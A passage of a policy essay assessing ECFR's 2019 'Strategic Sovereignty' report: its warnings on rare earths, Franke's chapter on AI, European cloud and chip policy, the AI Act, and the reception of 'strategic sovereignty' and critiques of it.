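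A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that Chinese investors had owned since 2017, shows why the vote might matter. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's decisions because it feared the owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. China then stopped exports of the chips that Nexperia packages there, and carmakers warned they would soon run out. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. It had acted alone, but much of the harm could have fallen on German car factories.

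### Rare earths

In the sanctions chapter, Geranmayeh and Lafont Rapnouil warned about Europe's dependence on China for rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. By 2025 the EU was getting about 98% of its rare-earth magnets from China.

On 4 April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. The controls applied to buyers everywhere, and by June some European car-parts makers had stopped production lines while they waited for licences. In October China announced wider rules. A product made abroad could need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The US had applied the same kind of rule to Airbus's sales to Iran, with a threshold of 10%. China suspended the October rules for a year after Trump met President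 Xi Jinping, but kept the April ones.

The warning was right, but the rest of the report gave it too little weight. None of the seven essays is about raw materials, and the work plan in the opening essay leaves them out. The threat of retaliation might deter China from cutting off supplies, but only mines, refineries and stockpiles would reduce the dependence, and they take years to build. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 aims to ensure that by 2030 no single outside country supplies more than 65% of the EU's needs for any strategic raw material. The EU is a long way from that target for magnets. The relief Europeans got in 2025 came mainly from a truce between China and the United States.

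### Franke's chapter on AI

Ulrike Franke's chapter, "Harnessing artificial intelligence", is mostly about "narrow" AI, systems for particular tasks such as reading medical scans. Franke thought countries that failed to adopt AI could fall as far behind as Britain's rivals did in the first industrial revolution. She was worried that most European governments, apart from the French, did not seem to regard AI as a geopolitical matter. She quoted an EU official who doubted there was a race because he wasn't sure anyone knew where the goal was.

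She describes talent, data and hardware as the three main inputs for AI, and Europe had trouble with each. Europe produced 28% of the AI papers in one large database, more than any other region, but many of its researchers left for better pay in the US. Its data was scattered across smaller countries with strict privacy rules, while American and Chinese companies had huge home markets. It relied on American companies for chips.

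Europe also had less venture capital. Investment in 2016 came to about €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the US, though these figures cover every kind of start-up. A Goldman Sachs list of 66 key AI companies from the same year included only nine European ones, though a bank's selection is only a rough guide. Almost half of the 12 companies it named in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, were European. The leading models of 2026 grew out of that field, but Europe's early presence there counted for surprisingly little.

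Franke made five recommendations:

- **Data:** Europeans should build shared, anonymised databases for research and encourage companies to contribute to them.
- **Investment:** Governments should spend more on start-ups and research, including ambitious long shots, and should favour kinds of AI that need less data.
- **Regulation:** Europe should treat regulation as a fourth input. It should set legal and ethical rules, award a seal to companies that follow them, and write the rules into trade deals.
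- **Defence:** Armed forces should use AI for work such as logistics, maintenance and intelligence analysis, but not for lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Education:** Countries should teach the public and policymakers about AI, as Finland was doing with its plan to train 1% of its population.

None of the five addresses hardware directly. This is the chapter's biggest gap, because Franke had clearly explained why chips mattered and how far Europe depended on others for them.

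### European AI in late 2026

By late 2026 the strongest public AI models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Google's models come from Google DeepMind, which grew partly out of the London company that Franke called Europe's one global champion in AI, though Google had already bought it in 2014. The best-known developer still in European hands is Mistral, in Paris. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Anthropic raised $13 billion the same month.

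This is much what Franke feared when she wrote that dependence on foreign chips could lead to dependence on foreign AI applications. Her advice about data has held up less well. She hoped Europe could make up for its smaller data sets with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. AI companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, but they still train their systems on vast amounts of data as well. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, which Europe is short of too.

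She was more right about defence. She thought AI might help middle powers compete, because algorithms are cheaper to develop than fighter jets. Helsing, a company founded in Munich in 2021, supplies AI-equipped drones to Ukraine, and investors valued it at about €12 billion in 2025.

The shortage of computing power is partly a shortage of European cloud companies, which rent out computers in large data centres. EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70%. The economics chapter raised the question of whether cloud computing should be located within the EU. That would help only a little, because an American company with a data centre in Frankfurt must still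 obey American law.

The Commission published this proposal on 3 June 2026 as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The proposal would also rank cloud services by how well they are protected from foreign control, and require governments to assess which public services need the safer ones. By 2035 the Commission hopes to raise the European share of the market for cloud and AI computing to 30%, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Foreign companies would still hold most of the market if that target were met.

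The package also includes a second Chips Act. The Commission wants to double the EU's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by 2030, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU proposes cloud and chip laws* (2026). The Commission set the same target for the first Chips Act, in 2023, but a year later it forecast a share of 11.7% for 2030.

Neither the cloud law nor the new computers it might pay for would make Europe independent. The EU's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, runs on about 24,000 chips from the American company Nvidia. But "Strategic Sovereignty" did not call for independence, and Europe has something to bargain with, because the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. So far, the US has made the most political use of this. Under American pressure, the Dutch government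 has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019. Europeans had mastered a key technology, as the economics chapter recommended, but still found it difficult to set their own policy on who could buy it.

The cloud law may face similar pressure. It was still in the legislative process on 18 November, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and critics, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory.

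### Did regulation give Europe power?

Franke expected the most from regulation. She argued that most multinational companies need the European market and so have to meet its standards, which could make the EU a "norm-setter" for AI even if it built few leading systems.

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It sets separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.

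The main rules for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, but the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval. The rules will now apply from December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards had appeared by then.

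The best evidence for Franke's view is that American companies adapt to European rules. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They agreed to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most powerful models, assess the risk of severe harm. Meta refused to sign, but the EU's AI law still applies to it. The EU achieved this without having a leading AI company of its own. South Korea has also passed an AI law with extra requirements for high-impact systems, though again its similarity to the EU's law does not prove that the EU influenced it.

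Franke also hoped that strict rules would help European companies by making people trust their products more. There is little sign of this so far. The closest thing to her seal for ethical AI is the CE mark that high-risk systems will have to carry, and the delay has postponed that too.

Some critics think the rules have done harm. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" (Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The cost of compliance may well discourage some European start-ups, but it can't be the main reason Europe is behind, because Franke's figures on companies and venture capital date from eight years before the AI Act.

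A more serious objection is that regulation lets Europeans influence how companies sell AI in Europe but doesn't ensure that those companies will keep selling it. If the US government ordered American companies to cut off a European customer, the AI Act would not help. The Commission concedes in its cloud proposal that the act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". The US has also been pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules, so even the power to regulate depends partly on whether European governments are willing to risk American retaliation.

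## How was the report received, and did it change the EU debate?

ECFR published "Strategic Sovereignty" a month after the European elections of May 2019, while national leaders were bargaining over who would run the EU's institutions. In a companion paper, *From Plaything to Player*, Leonard and Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, warned that if the EU's incoming leaders didn't change Europe's approach to foreign policy, it would probably not matter who came after them. But the new leaders were getting plenty of other advice.

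### The rival papers of 2019

Twenty-nine researchers contributed to SWP's study of strategic autonomy, which they addressed mainly to the German government. They wrote that governments could speed up EU foreign policy by gradually introducing majority voting on selected issues or by putting a directorate, a small leading group, in charge. They also reported that France worried about losing control under majority voting, and that smaller countries feared the large ones would regularly outvote them. Leonard and Shapiro recommend some majority voting but say little about who would lose by it.

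The SWP researchers also pointed out that people often explained the American rejection of international rules under Trump as an attempt to regain sovereignty. If Europeans used the same language without distancing themselves from that policy, they could help weaken the rules they wanted to protect.

In *Can Europe learn to play power politics?*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, the French political scientist Zaki Laïdi (2019) accepted that EU countries disagree about a lot. He thought the deeper cause of Europe's weakness was that the founders of the European project had built it against power politics. They signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, a year after American and Soviet pressure had forced Britain and France out of Suez. They then concentrated on trade and left strategy to national governments and the United States.

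Leonard and Shapiro also thought the EU's institutions suited a gentler world, but they expected new committees to help change the EU's habits. Laïdi expected Germany in particular to change slowly. His most original recommendation was that the EU form a political alliance with the members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan, Canada and Australia, to protect the multilateral trading system. The EU and the CPTPP countries began a formal trade dialogue in November 2025. By then Laïdi had spent several years advising Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief from 2019 to 2024, which probably gave him more influence than a think-tank paper could.

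The ECFR report stood out for its plan for new offices in Brussels, and for its new term.

### Who took up the term?

*European Sovereignty* (2021), a study from the EU's security research institute by Fiott, Alcaro and colleagues, tried to trace the origin of the term "strategic sovereignty". Its editor, Daniel Fiott, found that Macron said "sovereignty" 18 times and "strategic" three times in his 2017 Sorbonne speech, but never put them together. Fiott concludes that the term appears to have come mainly from think-tank analysts, and he cites Leonard and Shapiro's report and a 2020 European Parliament paper.

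This influence is documented but not very independent. Fiott's co-authors included Guntram Wolff, who had co-written ECFR's economics chapter, and Jana Puglierin, who ran ECFR's Berlin office. In an earlier version for the European Parliament, Alcaro, Fiott and colleagues (2021) called the notion "increasingly important" in EU debates, though some of them had helped to increase its importance.

Politicians also used the term. In May 2020 Angela Merkel called for "greater strategic sovereignty" for the EU, as Hans Kundnani, a former research director of ECFR, noted in *Europe's Sovereignty Conundrum* in Berlin Policy Journal. In November 2021 Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats included it in their coalition agreement, *Koalitionsvertrag 2021 2025*. They defined it mainly as being able to act in the world and depending less on others for energy, health, raw materials and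 digital technology, without closing Europe off. They also promised companies better protection against extraterritorial sanctions.

All this is close to what Leonard and Shapiro meant, and ECFR's influence on it is plausible. But coalition agreements don't list their sources, and the parties could have found similar language elsewhere. Two months earlier, for instance, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) had published *Smarte Souveränität* ("Smart Sovereignty", 2021).

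A later German coalition agreement calls for "comprehensive strategic sovereignty". The Robert Schuman Foundation quotes the passage and credits the concept to Macron. So does Attac, a network critical of globalisation, which thinks the term disguises great-power ambitions. By Fiott's count, both are wrong to credit him with the phrase, though his speech did start much of the wider debate.

The term "strategic sovereignty" has been less successful in Brussels, where the Commission has not used it to name a strategy or post as it has used related terms. The Commission promised "technological sovereignty" in its digital strategy of February 2020, and one of its vice-presidents has had "tech sovereignty" in her title since December 2024. It built its 2021 trade policy around "open strategic autonomy" and published an economic security strategy in 2023. Maroš Šefčovič is now the commissioner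 for trade and economic security.

One reason may be that the older term, "strategic autonomy", had already broadened by the time ECFR offered a broader one, so there was less need for it. National leaders used "strategic autonomy" in their defence conclusions of December 2013, according to FEPS's *Progressive pathways to European strategic autonomy* (2023), and officials later extended it to many other fields. "Economic security" also has the advantage that its users don't have to explain who is sovereign. Chatham House's *EU leaders echo de Gaulle, saying Europe must depend on no-one* (January 2026) still framed the whole debate as one about strategic autonomy. Vanden Eynde's *What Would It Take For Europe To Become a Global Geopolitical Power?* (June 2026) described "strategic sovereignty" as "something akin to a slogan".

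### What became of the proposed offices?

The opening essay's main proposal was a Strategic Sovereignty Committee in the Commission. The commissioners for foreign policy, trade, aid and enlargement already had a group led by the EU's foreign policy chief. Leonard and Shapiro wanted to add the commissioners for competition, economics and research, and to give the group permanent staff who would work with similar bodies in the most important national capitals.

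Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in December 2019, promised a "geopolitical Commission". She set up a regular meeting of senior aides, known as EXCO, to prepare the foreign-policy side of the commissioners' decisions. In 2025 she added the Security College, at which all the commissioners hear briefings on threats. Both meetings serve roughly the purpose Leonard and Shapiro had in mind, but they don't have the structure the two wanted.

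The report may have encouraged von der Leyen, since it came out at the right moment, but she had plenty of other reasons. Wolff evidently thought something was still missing, because in the 2021 study he and two co-authors proposed an "economic sovereignty committee".

The report's proposed task force on strategic industries resembles the Strategic Forum for Important Projects of Common European Interest, but the Commission had already created that forum in 2018, the year before the report. Several governments may subsidise such projects together under looser state-aid rules. In 2019 the forum recommended six industries for joint support, including hydrogen and cybersecurity.

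The EU has not created the report's proposed Financial Sanctions Enforcement Office, which would have punished companies that broke European sanctions and helped protect others from American ones. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Commission set up a task force to coordinate the freezing of Russian assets and appointed a sanctions envoy. A 2024 law requires governments to treat serious breaches of EU sanctions as crimes, but national authorities still investigate and punish them. These measures resemble the part of the proposal that dealt with enforcing Europe's own sanctions, but the war is enough to explain them.

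The Commission had already proposed majority voting on human rights positions in 2018, and Leonard and Shapiro asked for "a renewed push". Von der Leyen called for it again in 2020. In 2023 Germany, France and seven other countries formed a group to promote more majority voting in foreign policy. But no government loses its veto unless all of them agree, which they have not done.

In December 2025, EU governments got round the veto in one case by using an emergency economic clause in the EU treaties, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep Russia's central-bank assets frozen indefinitely. They could have thought of this without ECFR, but the report did recommend using economic powers for strategic purposes.

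Two smaller proposals match later events more closely. Leonard and Shapiro wanted emergency arbitration in case the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working, as it did in December 2019. The EU and Canada agreed on such a system in July 2019, and more countries joined a wider version in 2020, but trade lawyers had already suggested the idea in 2017. The editors also wanted an EU body to study how vulnerable societies were to foreign interference and recommend ways of resisting it. In November 2025 the Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience with a similar job, but the six-year gap makes it hard to give the report much credit.

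The Anti-Coercion Instrument is the law ECFR has the best claim to have influenced, because ECFR researchers published a design for such an instrument before the Commission did. That influence is only plausible, though, and most of the credit would belong to Hackenbroich's later task force.

### The objections

Kundnani made the most searching criticism in Berlin Policy Journal, although he was writing about "European sovereignty" in general. He argues that all states are legally sovereign, and that American sanctions on European companies don't change that. People who call for European sovereignty usually mean the ability to resist great powers, which Kundnani thinks is just another name for power. By that definition, only a handful of countries would be sovereign, and he isn't sure Japan would be one of them. And if American pressure violates Europe's sovereignty, the EU must also violate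 its neighbours' sovereignty when it makes them change their laws to join.

Leonard and Shapiro could answer part of this. They define strategic sovereignty as the ability to decide and bargain effectively, which countries can have to different degrees, so Japan could have a lot of it without being able to defy the US. But they would then almost be conceding Kundnani's point, because "bargaining power" would describe the same thing with less confusion. The comparison with the EU's neighbours is harder to answer. One could reply that countries choose whether to apply for membership, but American officials similarly say that European companies choose between the American and Iranian markets.

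Kundnani also asks who would be sovereign inside a sovereign Europe. He recalls that French and Dutch voters rejected the European Constitution in 2005, and that governments then put much of it into the Lisbon Treaty, which strengthened the EU's foreign policy machinery. *Sovereign Europe, Dangerous World* (Leonard and Shapiro, 2020) cites ECFR polls in which large numbers of citizens wanted the EU to have more power to act, but answering a poll doesn't give citizens any control over how the EU uses that power.

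Fiott thinks questions like Kundnani's are a reason to keep the word "sovereignty". In his chapter of *Beyond Autonomy*, by Martill, Dobber and colleagues, he associates autonomy with action and sovereignty with authority, so talking about sovereignty makes Europeans discuss who should decide, including how much to leave to technology companies. In the 2021 study he warns against making strategic sovereignty a goal in itself, since the EU treaties already set out the EU's aims.

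The Martens Centre's *European sovereignty between autonomy and dependence* (2023) tries to reconcile the two levels with a "sovereignty of sovereignties", in which the EU acts independently abroad and protects the differences between its members at home. The ideal is attractive, but someone still has to decide which aim takes priority when they conflict.

Leonard and Shapiro say they don't intend to transfer power or sovereignty to Brussels, but this is hard to reconcile with their proposals. A Commission office that punished companies for breaking sanctions would take over work that national authorities do now. Majority voting would remove each government's veto. Their best defence is that national officials would help staff the office and national leaders would approve the exceptions for industry, so governments would share power instead of losing it. A small country might well prefer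 being outvoted occasionally in Brussels to having Washington decide.

That is a good argument for pooling power, and it would be better to make it openly, as Laïdi does. He describes a "Gaullian" Europe, which has de Gaulle's concern with power but accepts that states must share more sovereignty to get it. The German parties also openly called for a federal European state and majority voting in foreign policy, in the same agreement in which they promised strategic sovereignty. Leonard and Shapiro had chosen their term partly to avoid suggesting such changes.

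Another objection is that institutions can't make governments agree. In the introduction to *Beyond Autonomy*, Benjamin Martill and Jeroen Dobber report that critics doubt whether Europeans have the political will or shared strategic culture for greater autonomy. Payam Ghalehdar replies in the same volume that such a culture would take decades to develop and isn't necessary, because the EU can benefit from its members' different outlooks.

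Leonard and Shapiro admit that their proposals are politically difficult and not enough on their own. They hope the new offices will gradually produce officials whose careers depend on protecting European sovereignty, and that governments will make deals across regions. A government worried about Russia, for example, might support one worried about North Africa in return for help. The EU has often worked like this, so the hope is reasonable. But the plan would take a long time to work, and would do little for a company facing American sanctions next month.

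Some people also worry that governments will use geopolitics as an excuse for protectionism. In 2020 two analysts at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked in the subtitle of a paper on digital sovereignty whether the EU was building "fortress Europe". The Netherlands and Spain insisted in a joint paper the next year that strategic autonomy should preserve an open economy. Fiott replies in *European Sovereignty* that such criticism usually disguises competitors' interests, and that most leading economies practise some protectionism.

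He may be right about the motives of American and Chinese critics, but the Dutch and Spanish governments weren't competitors trying to keep Europe weak. The economics chapter gives a better answer because it argues for strict competition law and narrow security exceptions. How well that works depends on how many industries succeed in being classified as strategic.

### What the editors changed

By November 2020 the pandemic had given Leonard and Shapiro new examples. In *Sovereign Europe, Dangerous World* they wrote that China stopped a shipment of medical supplies to the Netherlands after the Dutch renamed their trade office in Taiwan. They proposed separate agendas for health, the economy, digital technology, climate and security, which ECFR later presented as a "pentagon of strategic sovereignty" on its *European sovereignty* programme page. They also discussed Europe's dependence on lithium,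 cobalt and rare earths, which the 2019 work plan had left out.

Leonard and Shapiro also write that von der Leyen "took up some of these proposals" in a speech that September, when she called for medical stockpiles and a European agency for emergency health research. But she gave the speech two months before their paper came out, so she could have taken up their proposals only if she had heard them earlier.

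In 2019 Leonard and Shapiro objected to "strategic autonomy" partly because it suggested acting alone. In the 2020 paper they made two concessions: they wanted the EU to be ready to act "autonomously if it must", and they said the Commission's "open strategic autonomy" expressed the same point as their own term. They thought the argument over terminology often distracted from the real issues.

They also called the struggle among governments and EU institutions the "principal impediment" to their plans. They had opened the 2019 report with Iran because they thought Europeans had been united there and had still lost. The later view fits the evidence better, including the evidence about Iran in the report's sanctions chapter.

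ECFR's European Sovereignty Index of 2022 followed from the report. ECFR researchers scored each member state's contribution to European sovereignty in six fields, including defence, technology and migration. They considered commitment as well as capabilities, so a country could not score well on wealth alone.

After Russia's invasion, researchers at SWP adopted the term "strategic sovereignty". They thought the goal had become more important, but expected Europe to depend more on the United States. In April 2023 Shapiro and Puglierin argued in an ECFR paper, *The art of vassalisation*, that this dependence was already growing. They noted that the EU's economy was somewhat larger than America's in 2008, but that by 2022 the American economy was nearly a third larger than those of the EU and Britain combined. The comparison exaggerates the change because the euro was unusually strong against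 the dollar in 2008, but the US economy had clearly grown faster.

Shapiro and Puglierin wanted western European countries to station more troops in the east and to discuss a European nuclear deterrent. They wrote that Europeans had not achieved strategic sovereignty because governments had never agreed on what it should look like, who would pay for it or who would make decisions in a crisis. Shapiro, who had helped to define the term four years earlier, was now close to asking Kundnani's question about who would be sovereign.

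In 2019 Leonard and Shapiro called a break-up of the transatlantic alliance unthinkable. In January 2026 Leonard, with the writers Timothy Garton Ash and Ivan Krastev, published an ECFR survey in which fewer than one in five people in the EU countries polled regarded the United States as an ally.
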